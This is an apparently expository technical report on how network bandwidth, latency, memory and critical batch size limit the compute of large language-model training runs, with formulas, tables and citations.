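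The 4.5-microsecond floor would limit a square multiplication this small before memory bandwidth did. Memory bandwidth matters more when a chip multiplies a large weight matrix by only a few tokens. With 100 tokens, the chip loads every weight but uses each one only 100 times, which limits the chip to about a third of its peak rate.

Larger runs push chips towards such shapes. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so in a run of fixed length the number of chips has to grow just as fast. Unless the batch grows too, the arithmetic in one step grows only in proportion to the parameters, so each chip does less arithmetic per step.

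### What each kind of parallelism has to send

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how many numbers the chips receive from each other in one training step. In the table, k is the number of chips, b the batch size, L the number of layers and N the number of parameters. Each token has w numbers between layers and f numbers in the middle of the feed-forward network. The example model has 100 layers, 121 billion parameters, w = 12,288 and f = 49,152, and it trains on a batch of 4 million tokens. The row for expert parallelism assumes a mixture-of-experts model with experts of the same width.

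| Method | Numbers received per step | Example with 64 chips | With four times the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 2 × N × (k − 1) | 1.5e13 | × 4 |
| Pipeline parallelism | 2 × b × w × (k − 1) | 6e12 | × 4 |
| Tensor parallelism | about 8 × b × L × √(w × f × k) | 6e14 | × 2 |
| Expert parallelism | 2 × b × w × (L − 1) × (k − 1)/k | 1e13 | almost unchanged |

Tensor parallelism sends by far the most data in this example, but its traffic grows more slowly than that of data or pipeline parallelism. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, tensor parallelism becomes the better choice in very large clusters that are short of network bandwidth. When network latency is the bottleneck, data parallelism does best, because it adds the network delay only twice per step.

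Large runs should combine the methods, because the total traffic is the sum of each method's traffic, while the total number of chips is the product of each method's chip count. In the example, 4,096 chips would exchange about 1e15 numbers per step with data parallelism alone, but only about 2e13, nearly 50 times fewer, with 64-way data and 64-way pipeline parallelism.

For a dense model on a large cluster, traffic is lowest when data and pipeline parallelism each grow with the fourth root of the number of chips and tensor parallelism grows with the square root. A developer with 16 times as many chips would double data and pipeline parallelism and quadruple tensor parallelism. Total traffic would only double, so each chip would receive an eighth as much data. But it would do only a sixteenth as much arithmetic, so communication would take up a larger share of the time.

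Many developers now use fully sharded data parallelism, in which each chip stores only a fraction of every weight matrix and gathers the rest from other chips shortly before it needs them. This saves memory, but Fan and colleagues calculate that it takes 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism when the chips process the whole batch at once. If the chips split the batch into microbatches, they usually have to gather the weights again for each one.

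### Idle time in pipelines

Pipeline parallelism also wastes time while the pipeline fills and empties. With p stages and m microbatches, each chip is idle for this share of the step:

(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m).

A pipeline with eight stages and eight microbatches leaves its chips idle 47% of the time. With 32 microbatches, this falls to 18%. Engineers can get the same 18% with eight microbatches by giving each chip four separate groups of layers instead of one, so that each microbatch passes through the pipeline four times. The chips then have to send about four times as many messages.

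The zero-bubble method of Qi and colleagues can remove the idle time completely by filling it with weight-gradient calculations. It needs at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p stages, or 15 for eight stages, and about twice as much memory as the schedule with several groups of layers per chip.

However, splitting a batch into more microbatches leaves fewer tokens in each multiplication. A chip normally has to load its weights and update its running gradient totals for every microbatch, so small microbatches make the memory problem worse. Fan and colleagues describe the same conflict in current training, where larger microbatches make multiplications more efficient but leave too few microbatches in a fixed batch to fill the pipeline. On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, their software without a pipeline was 1.27 to 1.31 times as fast as a tuned set-up with four pipeline stages.

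### Where utilization drops

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate the threshold by asking how small each piece of work can get before moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. They treat an eight-chip server as one large chip because the slowest links run between servers. Each server holds a d × d block of weights and processes n tokens at a time.

The network determines the smallest useful d. In the forward and backward passes, a server does 6 × d² × n MAC for each group of n tokens and receives about 8 × d × n numbers. Larger blocks therefore need more arithmetic for each number received. The two take equally long when

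d = 4R / (3 × B_net),

where R is the server's arithmetic rate in MAC per second and B_net is how many numbers it can receive per second.

Memory bandwidth sets the smallest n. The server has to read and rewrite d² running gradient totals for every d² × n MACs, so n must be at least R/B_mem, where B_mem is the number of values it can read and write back per second. For a server of H100s, d is about 26,400 and the smallest n is 591.

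With one layer per pipeline stage and 2L microbatches, the batch provides enough work for b × N / (4 × L × d² × n) servers. Multiplying this by R and the length of the run gives the most compute that the servers can deliver at good utilization. Under the Chinchilla rule, this has to equal the 60N² MAC that training requires. Solving for N leads to a compute limit of

T = (1/960) × (b/L × R × t_train / (d² × n))² MAC.

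With the usual 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, the result is 1.9e28 FLOP. A run of that size would train a model with 13 trillion parameters on about 2.4 million H100s. A developer with the equivalent of 100 million H100s, as Epoch AI projects for 2030, would have far more chips than it could use efficiently in one run.

The formula leaves out many details, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph check it with a simulation. For a given amount of compute, the program calculates the model's shape and batch size, tries every way of dividing the work, and searches for the smallest cluster that can finish within three months. It accounts for delays, several levels of memory inside the chip, and different link speeds within and between servers.

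| Chip | Formula, dense models (FLOP) | Simulation, dense models (FLOP) | Simulation, mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 1e27 | 3e27 | 2e27 |
| A100 | 3e28 | 3e28 | 2e29 |
| H100 | 2e28 | 2e28 | 7e28 |

The two methods agree closely for dense models, but this confirms the algebra more than the inputs, because both rely on similar assumptions about batch size and depth. For mixture-of-experts models, the simulation's larger batches should cancel the effect of sparsity, but the simulated thresholds range from slightly lower to about seven times higher. Faster batch growth could raise the H100's threshold to as much as 3e33 FLOP.

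### Why the H100 does worse than the A100

Since d and n themselves depend on the hardware, the threshold is proportional to

B_net⁴ × B_mem² / R⁴.

Between the A100 and H100 servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph compare, the arithmetic rate rose 3.2-fold, network bandwidth doubled and memory bandwidth rose 2.2-fold. Together, these changes lower the threshold by about a quarter. A faster chip finishes each piece of work sooner and then waits for data, so each piece has to be larger to keep the chip busy, and fewer chips can share the run.

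The H100 is still the better chip for a large run. It is faster than the A100 in every respect, so the same number of H100s would finish sooner. The lower threshold only means that H100s would start to waste part of their extra speed in smaller runs.

Measurements on much smaller clusters show the same effect. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, trained the same model on A100s and H100s, using the best way of dividing the work for each chip. Utilization was 60% on the A100s and 41% on the H100s. They attribute the drop to communication that the H100s could no longer overlap with arithmetic.

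### A latency limit for efficient training

Even with enough bandwidth, efficiency would fall at about 3e30 FLOP, the latency limit for schedules that keep every chip busy. The factor of nine between this limit and the ceiling comes from the number of multiplications in each step.

At the ceiling, a step lasts as long as 4L multiplications in sequence. In an efficient pipeline with one layer per stage, each chip processes 2L microbatches. Each microbatch requires six multiplications per layer, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, where the chip also calculates weight gradients. None of the six can take less than 9 microseconds, so a step lasts at least as long as 2L × 6 = 12L multiplications in sequence.

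With 100 layers, the minimum step time is 10.8 milliseconds instead of 3.6. The largest possible run shrinks with the square of the step time, so tripling the step time makes that run one ninth as large.

### Faster links and shorter delays

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better hardware. In one case, every delay within and between chips was ten times shorter. In another, NVLink connected all the chips in the cluster instead of only those within a server.

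| Hardware | Threshold, dense models (FLOP) | Threshold, mixture-of-experts models (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2e28 | 7e28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| NVLink between all chips | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| NVLink between all chips and delays ten times shorter | 5e31 | 1e32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays ten times shorter | 9e31 | 6e32 |

For dense models, shorter delays alone raise the threshold fivefold, and faster links alone raise it 20-fold. Both together raise it 2,500-fold, to 5e31 FLOP, because either improvement alone leaves the other bottleneck in place. That is above the present ceiling, but the ceiling would also rise a hundredfold if all delays were ten times shorter.

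When the simulation uses NVLink everywhere and keeps today's latencies, efficiency falls at 4e29 FLOP, well below the 3e30 FLOP that the latency formula gives. The formula's figure is therefore probably too high for a real cluster.

Cost could stop developers before latency does. At the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 per hour for an H100, a run of 1e30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars, and a run at the 2e28 threshold would cost at least $20 billion.

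### The threshold for a 72-chip rack

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results only go up to the H100. The following calculation, which is not theirs, applies their formula to Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 newer Blackwell chips through NVLink. It counts the whole rack as one large chip, just as a server counted as one before.

A GB200 rack performs 180 petaFLOP (1.8e17 FLOP) per second on ordinary matrices at 16-bit precision, or 9e16 MAC per second, according to *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. NVIDIA's *Grace Blackwell GB200* lists 360 petaFLOP per second, but this applies only to matrices with many zeros. The rack's memory moves 576 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists 72 network ports of 400 gigabits per second each, which together receive 1.8e12 16-bit numbers per second from other racks.

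These values give a d of about 67,000 and an n of 625. With 4 million tokens, 100 layers and three months, the threshold is 2.2e29 FLOP, about 11 times the H100's.

The whole improvement comes from the size of the rack. Each Blackwell chip does 2.5 times as much arithmetic as an H100 but has the same 400-gigabit connection to the outside. In servers of eight, these chips would have a threshold of about 3e27 FLOP, one-seventh of the H100's.

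The result could change if the rack's fast on-chip memory could hold all the weights and gradients assigned to the rack, because n could then fall to 16. The memory would need room for about 18 billion numbers. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives memory sizes for the closely related GB300. With those sizes, and assuming about 150 processors per chip, a rack's caches, shared memory and registers can hold only around 7 billion numbers.

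The newer GB300 rack has 800-gigabit-per-second ports, according to NVIDIA's *DGX GB300*. If everything else stays the same, doubling the network bandwidth raises the threshold 16-fold, to about 3.5e30 FLOP. That is slightly above the latency limit for efficient training, so latency would become the main constraint.

Both results are optimistic because they use datasheet values. If the network reached only 80% of its listed bandwidth, the thresholds would fall by more than half. The formula also ignores delays, which mattered in the simulation with NVLink between all chips.

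Early measurements fit the idea that large racks help. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 368 teraFLOP per second per chip on H100s and 1,048 on GB200s (a teraFLOP is 1e12 FLOP). Training speed per chip rose 2.8-fold while the chips' peak speed rose 2.5-fold, so utilization improved slightly, whereas it had fallen from the A100 to the H100. The comparison is rough because the runs did not all use the same number of chips.

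Software has to change to benefit from these racks. Sul and colleagues tested programs for training mixture-of-experts layers on 72-chip racks. In nearly half the configurations, a simple program built from standard parts was faster than any specialized one. They wrote a single kernel that covers a layer's experts and the exchanges between them. Unlike the megakernels for inference, it also handles the backward pass. In a production run on 512 chips, it made training 1.41 times as fast.

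### Falling utilization in real clusters

Real clusters lose efficiency at far smaller scales than 2e28 FLOP. Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2,048 H100s with fully sharded data parallelism, keeping the work per chip constant. From 128 to 2,048 chips, speed per chip fell by 37% but power use per chip fell by only 6%, so each token took about 50% more energy. The chips gathered weights by passing them around a ring, which takes longer as the number of chips grows.

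This loss is consistent with the theory, because the threshold depends on how many chips share a model and batch of a given size. A small model can leave each chip with too little work even on a small cluster. Fernandez and colleagues also used only one kind of parallelism at first. When they added tensor parallelism, training on 2,048 chips became 53% faster, which fits the argument for combining methods.

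Fixing the batch while adding chips is a closer test of the theory, because each chip then gets less work. These three studies did so:

| Study | Model | Chips | Tokens per chip in the largest test | Speed per chip, compared with the smallest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 16 to 256 | 512 | less than 38% |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 7 billion parameters | 16 to 256 | 16,384 | 87% |
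| Fan and colleagues | 2 trillion parameters, mixture of experts | 6,144 to 12,288 | 8,192 | 92% |

*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on language models for Portuguese, describes a model that lost far less speed than Fernandez and colleagues' model of the same size on the same number of chips. Its batch was 32 times as large, but the hardware and software also differed, so batch size may not explain the whole gap. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* reports about 80% efficiency for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model on 4,096 chips, after engineers had reworked the model and its communication.

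When the batch grows with the cluster, efficiency can stay high. Fan and colleagues kept 98% of the speed per chip when they went from 4,096 to 12,288 chips. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports about 90% efficiency for a 220-billion-parameter model on the Aurora supercomputer when going from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (separately counted parts of its chips). Most of the loss had appeared by about 1,500 tiles. Efficiency followed a similar pattern when every expert received the same number of tokens, so uneven use of the experts was not the cause.

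Some of the losses come from waiting for slow chips, a delay that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation leaves out. Fan and colleagues tested another Nvidia program, Megatron-FSDP, on the shortened DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its speed per chip fell by 21% as the number of chips rose from 256 to 1,024, although the time spent on arithmetic hardly changed. In the backward pass, the time chips spent waiting for weights rose from 0.34 to 1.26 seconds per step. On 512 chips, this wait varied widely from step to step, almost entirely because some chips started their exchanges late.

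Efficiency also depends on where a job runs in the network. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes a scheduler that assigns work so that chips that communicate often are close together in the network. On more than 9,600 chips, the scheduler raised training speed by 10.6%.

Current training runs already use only a modest share of their chips' peak rate. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) reports average utilization of 33% in tests on 128 to 12,288 chips. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% during steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% when the slow periods after restarts are included.

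## How large a batch can usefully be

Larger batches would keep big clusters busier and raise the latency limit on training compute, which quadruples when the batch doubles at a given depth. With enough chips, a developer could use as large a batch as they liked, but beyond some size the extra tokens barely improve each update, so the model needs almost as many steps as before.

### Noise in the gradient

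Ideally, each update would follow the gradient of the loss over all the text the model could learn from. The chips calculate only the average gradient over one batch, which differs from the true gradient because of which passages happen to be in the batch. This random error is called gradient noise. Its size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the tokens in a batch halves it.

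McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this noise slows training. They approximate the loss around the current weights with a quadratic function and calculate the step length that lowers it most on average. The noisier the gradient, the shorter that step has to be. With the best step length, one update lowers the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B),

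where B is the batch size and ΔL_max is the improvement from a gradient without noise. B_noise is the gradient noise scale. A batch of exactly this size achieves half the best possible improvement, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91%. Far below the noise scale, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Far above it, doubling the batch adds almost nothing.

The exact noise scale depends on how the loss curves in every direction, which is expensive to calculate. McCandlish and colleagues mostly use a simpler version:

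B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|².

Here |G| is the length of the true gradient, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient between training examples, summed over all the weights. When the batch size equals B_simple, the random error in the estimated gradient is typically as long as the true gradient. The gradient gets shorter as the model improves, but the variation between examples stays roughly the same, so the noise scale grows during training.

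The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. McCandlish and colleagues checked this on recurrent language models, an older design, and found that models of different sizes had about the same noise scale at the same loss. Larger models ended up with a larger noise scale only because they reached a lower loss.

### Trading data for steps

Over a whole run, this theory leads to a simple trade-off. To reach a given loss with batch size B, a model needs

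steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

tokens = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

S_min is the number of steps training needs with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of tokens it needs with a very small one. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. The theory predicts that B_crit roughly equals the noise scale, averaged over the run.

| Batch size | Steps, compared with the minimum | Tokens, compared with the minimum |
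|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the critical size | 11 | 1.1 |
| The critical size | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times the critical size | 1.1 | 11 |

Increasing the batch from the critical size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but takes 5.5 times the data. A run at the critical size needs twice the minimum number of steps, so a larger batch can at most halve the number of steps.

The number of steps is fixed at the latency wall, so raising the batch from the critical size to ten times that size would multiply the effective data by only 1.8. Effective data here means the amount from which an efficient small-batch run would learn as much. The Chinchilla rule then allows 1.8 times the parameters, making the larger run worth 3.3 times the compute, though it would use 18 times as much. Even an unlimited batch would be worth no more than four times the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's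 formula treats every token in the batch as fully useful, whereas in this theory a run at the critical size learns only as much from 20 tokens per parameter as an efficient run would from 10.

McCandlish and colleagues tested the trade-off on image recognition, language modelling and video games. They did full training runs at many batch sizes and tuned the learning rate (the factor that sets the step length) separately for each. The curve fitted most tasks well. The critical size ranged from about 20 images to millions of game observations, and the simple noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten.

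For modern language models, that prediction seems to fail. Merrill and colleagues measured the noise scale in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open language model. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they found by experiment, and in the larger model the two also changed differently during training. The theory assumes the simplest form of gradient descent, which developers of language models don't use, and the shortcut to B_simple assumes that the loss curves equally in all directions. The trade-off curve is more reliable, because researchers can fit it to training runs without measuring the noise.

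### How the critical size grows with scale

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main assumption is that the critical batch size should be inversely proportional to the reducible loss. They argue that the closer a model is to the true distribution of text, the harder it is to tell the two apart, so detecting which way to improve takes more samples. Under the Chinchilla rule, the reducible loss falls roughly as C^(-1/6), where C is training compute, so the batch can grow roughly as C^(1/6). It then takes a million times the compute to justify a batch ten times as large. They take their starting point of 4.2 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP from OpenAI's GPT-3, but they have no measurements of the growth rate.

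In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues report measurements on five models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained with batches of 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens. For each model, they recorded the loss after training on about 20 tokens per parameter with a batch of 131,000 tokens, then counted how many steps other batch sizes needed to reach the same loss. They kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over recent steps so that they didn't have to fix the length of each run in advance.

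The critical batch size rose with scale, but model size and data had grown together, so Zhang and colleagues separated them. When they trained models of 151 million to 1.2 billion parameters on the same 3 billion tokens, the critical size hardly changed (it grew as N^0.087). When they trained a single model of 302 million parameters on more and more data, it rose about as fast as when both grew. Their law depends only on the number of training tokens. Epoch AI converts it to

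B = 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens.

At 1 trillion tokens, this gives a batch of 7.8 million. Under the Chinchilla rule, the batch grows as C^0.235, faster than C^(1/6).

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the weak effect of model size. With suitable initial weights and learning rates, very wide networks all learn in nearly the same way, so widening them further can't change the critical batch size. For the effect of data, they analyse the much simpler problem of fitting a linear function, and find that the critical size can grow as the amount of data raised to a power between 0 and 1/2. This supports the law's claim that the critical size grows with data more than it supports the exact exponent.

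Later work mostly agrees with them about model size. Merrill and colleagues report that *Power Lines* (2025), by Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, also found a critical batch size that grows with the square root of the number of tokens and hardly depends on the model. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a three-term formula for the loss to two collections of training runs. In that formula too, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss depends on the amount of data but hardly on model size.

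Some researchers already rely on the law to plan experiments. For training runs of 1 billion to 152 billion tokens, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) set the batch at least 20% below the value from Zhang and colleagues' formula, which is 3.2 million tokens for a run of 152 billion.

The law may underestimate the critical batch size for some training methods. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the law gives a critical size of about 0.9 million. The best loss varied by no more than 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by no more than 0.004 when the batch rose to 2 million. These runs used a new optimization method, which may partly explain the difference between their results and the law.

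### What counts as critical

These studies define the critical batch size differently. Zhang and colleagues define it as the size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than it would with a small batch. At McCandlish and colleagues' critical size, a run needs 100% more.

The two definitions give very different batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues publish the curve they fitted for each model, so both sizes can be calculated. For the model with 1.2 billion parameters, their own definition gives 1.3 million tokens, and McCandlish and colleagues' gives 5.7 million. At 1.3 million tokens, the model still needs 5.4 times the minimum number of steps. Raising the batch to 5.7 million would cut the number of steps by a factor of 2.7 but require 63% more data.

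A developer with ordinary time limits might not want that exchange. It would be attractive near the latency wall, where steps would be scarcer than chips, although the extra data might be hard to find. The critical batch size also grows faster with scale under McCandlish and colleagues' definition, rising about fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 3.4-fold under the 20% definition.

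The optimal batch size is the one that gives the lowest final loss for a fixed number of tokens, whereas the critical batch size is the point beyond which larger batches stop saving many steps in reaching a fixed loss. Someone who only wants the best model from a given amount of data needs the optimal size, and someone who also wants to finish quickly needs the critical size.

In McCandlish and colleagues' theory, a smaller batch always uses data at least as well as a larger one, so the optimal batch size would be one example. Real training runs often do worse with very small batches, partly because the optimizer's settings need careful adjustment. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* notes that some earlier formulas can describe the critical size but wrongly put the optimal size at one. Its own formula allows for both a critical size and an optimal size above one.

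The distinction matters for the highest published ceiling, 3e36 FLOP, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical size grows as C^0.33, based on a result from Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek (2024). But Bi and colleagues measured the optimal size, as Zhang and colleagues and *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) point out. Bi and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of a larger model.

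Their result still bears on the critical size, which by Zhang and colleagues' definition must be larger than the optimal size. If the optimal batch is 4.2 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP and grows as C^0.33, it exceeds Zhang and colleagues' critical batch beyond about 2e26 FLOP, so the two laws can't both hold past that point. It will remain unclear which one fails until someone measures both batch sizes on the same large models.

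### Growth during a single run

The noise falls and rises with the state of the model, so a single critical batch size for a whole run hides much of the variation. To measure this variation, Merrill and colleagues took saved copies of OLMo from different points in training and continued each one with several batch sizes, multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grew. After 2 billion more tokens, they looked for the largest batch whose loss was within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches.

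The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions gave similar curves. The method assumes that a run that has recovered after 2 billion tokens stays on course. Merrill and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily.

This suggests starting with a small batch and enlarging it during the run, which engineers call a batch ramp-up or warmup. Merrill and colleagues tried it on the 1-billion-parameter model. They began with 4.2 million tokens per batch and doubled the batch size after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. After 608 billion tokens, they trained all the models on a final 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero.

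| Batch | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on question-answering tasks (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 million tokens throughout | none | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| Ramp-up from 4.2 to 16.8 million | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 16.8 million tokens throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

The ramp-up gave the lowest loss with 43% fewer steps, although the small batch did slightly better on the questions. Using the large batch from the start (last row) cut the number of steps to a quarter and raised the training loss by only 0.002 compared with the small batch. A developer whose number of steps was limited by latency would probably accept that higher loss.

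A ramp-up saves fewer steps than its final batch size suggests, because the early batches are small. In Merrill and colleagues' schedule, the 168 billion tokens processed before the final phase made up 28% of the data but took 46% of the steps. In a run limited by latency, each of those early steps would take as long as a later one.

The levelling-off is harder to reconcile with a law in which the critical batch size keeps growing. If the critical size rose with the square root of the tokens seen so far, its average over a run would also follow a square-root law, whereas if it rose only logarithmically, the average would grow far more slowly. Merrill and colleagues work through both cases and leave open which one fits. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical size of 17 million tokens at about 5 trillion training tokens, so longer runs would show whether it stops growing at that size.

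### The ceiling under each law

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula can take any of these laws as its input. The following calculation, which none of the papers contains, uses the formula of Zhang and colleagues with its own constant. It keeps the Chinchilla rule, a run of three months and 9 microseconds per multiplication, and lets the depth grow as 0.088 × N^0.27. The largest run that finishes on time then satisfies

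(20N / b) × 4 × L × t_L = t_train, with b = 17.75 × (20N)^0.47 and L = 0.088 × N^0.27.

Putting in the numbers gives N^0.80 ≈ 9e12, with these results:

- The model has about 16 quadrillion parameters and 2,070 layers.
- It trains on 310 quadrillion tokens in batches of 3 billion.
- The run has 106 million steps of 75 milliseconds each.
- Training takes 2.9e34 FLOP, over a thousand times the usual ceiling of 2.3e31.

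The same growth rate gave only 2e33 FLOP when the calculation started from a reference run with 4 million tokens per batch and 100 layers. For a run of that size, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 7.8 million tokens and the depth curve gives 68 layers. The ratio of batch to depth therefore starts 2.8 times as high, which raises the ceiling about 14-fold.

The result lies far outside the tested range. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 1.2 billion parameters and trained on about 25 billion tokens. The calculated run has 13 million times as many of each, which takes over 100 trillion times the compute, and its batch is 350 times as large as the largest they tried. Extrapolating this far also makes the result sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Their alternative fits have exponents of 0.48 for a 10% overhead and 0.44 for a 50% overhead, which give ceilings of 4e34 and 9e33 FLOP.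 Counting the 20% of extra tokens that their main definition implies would lower the ceiling of 2.9e34 FLOP by about a quarter.

The table applies the same method to the other laws. The laws based on compute start from 4.2 million tokens at 3e23 FLOP.

| How the usable batch grows | Batch for a run of 1e29 FLOP (tokens) | Batch at the ceiling (tokens) | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at 17 million tokens | 17 million | 17 million | 8e30 |
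| As C^(1/6), inferred from the loss | 35 million | 120 million | 2e32 |
| As D^0.47, measured on small models | 150 million | 3 billion | 3e34 |
| As C^0.33, measured for the optimal size | 270 million | 100 billion | 8e36 |

The ceilings for C^(1/6) and C^0.33 are two to three times as high as the earlier ones because the depth curve gives fewer than 100 layers for the reference run.

Data would run out before latency became the limit in most of these cases. Under the Chinchilla rule, even the highest estimate in Epoch AI's range for the data available by 2030 is enough for only 1.2e32 FLOP. The latency limit is lower than that only in the case where the batch stops growing at 17 million tokens. Latency is therefore likely to be the tighter limit only if useful batches grow very slowly or developers find or generate much more data.

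Larger batches would improve efficiency even for training runs far below the ceiling. When Epoch AI used Zhang and colleagues' law in its full simulation, H100s began to lose efficiency at about 3e30 FLOP instead of 2e28. This requires less extrapolation than estimating the ceiling, but it still assumes that the law holds for runs ten billion times as large as any in the experiments.

### Batch sizes in large models

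Most disclosed batches are modest. Epoch AI gives 4 million tokens for both GPT-3 and Falcon-180B. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 4.2 million and the 1-billion version 2.1 million by default. Chinchilla's batch doubled to 3 million tokens halfway through the run, though Zhang and colleagues' formula would have allowed about 9 million.

These numbers are weak evidence of how large a batch the models could have tolerated, because their developers had enough time for the steps they needed and a smaller batch uses data slightly better. The rumoured 60 million tokens for GPT-4 would be a clear exception. Nvidia's engineers have also run steps of about 100 million tokens on 12,288 chips, in speed tests by Fan and colleagues, but those tests didn't measure how well the model learned.

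The model in those speed tests is a mixture-of-experts model, and by most accounts so is GPT-4. Such models may tolerate larger batches. With a sparsity factor of 8, each expert receives about an eighth of the batch, so its gradient is noisier than a dense layer's. If the experts' noise were all that mattered, the batch could grow in proportion to the sparsity factor E. But the attention weights process every token and would gain much less from a larger batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch grows with the square root of E, which is between proportional growth and no growth.

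There is little evidence for any of these growth rates. Zhang et al. and Merrill et al. both experimented on dense models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a sparsity factor of 8 for GPT-4, which would mean about 7.5 million tokens per expert if the rumoured batch size is right. That is within a factor of two of the batches in large dense models, as one would expect if the batch could grow in proportion to E. But OpenAI may have accepted some wasted tokens to finish sooner. With a sparsity factor of 8, a batch that grew eightfold would raise the ceiling to 1.8e32 FLOP, over 60 times as high as with an unchanged batch.

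## Optimizers that make larger batches useful

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, affects how large a batch can usefully be. Once a batch is large enough to average away most of the gradient noise, progress per step depends on how the loss curves around the current weights, and some optimizers handle that curvature better than others. The best evidence suggests that newer optimizers such as Muon can use batches two to three times as large as those AdamW, the usual choice for language models, can use. That would raise the latency ceiling from 2.3e31 FLOP to roughly 1e32 or 2e32.

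### Noise and curvature

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, study the question with a noisy quadratic model. The loss is a bowl that curves more steeply in some directions than in others, and each gradient contains random noise. With plain gradient descent, the expected loss in one direction after t steps is approximately

(1 − αh)^(2t) × starting loss + α × c / (2B × (2 − αh)),

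where α is the learning rate, h the curvature in that direction, c the noise variance for a single example and B the batch size.

The first term shrinks with every step, and the second is a floor on the loss caused by noise. A larger batch lowers the floor, but only a higher learning rate makes the first term shrink faster. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, because above 2/h each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

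If the steepest direction curves 1,000 times as much as the flattest, and the learning rate is 1/h, where h is the curvature in the steepest direction, then the distance to the minimum in the flattest direction shrinks by 0.1% per step. Halving that distance takes about 690 steps, however large the batch.

A preconditioner rescales the gradient to make the curvatures more alike. Dividing each direction's gradient by the square root of its curvature reduces the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest from 1,000 to about 32, and the same halving takes 22 steps. But the rescaling also raises the noise floor in the flattest direction about 32-fold, so the batch has to be 32 times as large to bring it back down. In this example, the preconditioner reduces the number of steps by nearly the same factor as it increases the batch size. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next,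 also reduces the number of steps but requires a larger batch.

In the trade-off curve of McCandlish and colleagues, a better preconditioner lowers the minimum number of steps. If the minimum number of tokens stays the same, the critical batch size rises by the same factor. Consistent with this, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that two preconditioned methods, Adam and K-FAC, had much larger critical batch sizes on real networks than gradient descent with momentum.

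Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, tested the role of curvature in a small language model. Raising the batch from 128,000 to 2 million tokens partway through training made the loss higher than in a run that kept the small batch. They then repeated the switch but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed 35 to 59.5% of the extra loss at most points in training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The benefit disappeared near the end, when the learning rate was falling.

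### Learning-rate rules, LARS and LAMB

The first attempts to use larger batches changed only the learning rate. The linear scaling rule, which Dang and colleagues trace to a 2017 paper by Goyal and colleagues, doubles the learning rate when the batch size doubles, because the optimizer makes half as many updates and each must move the weights twice as far. Engineers usually add a warm-up, which starts the learning rate low and raises it over the early steps. A more cautious rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the factor by which the batch size grows, which keeps the random part of each update the same size.

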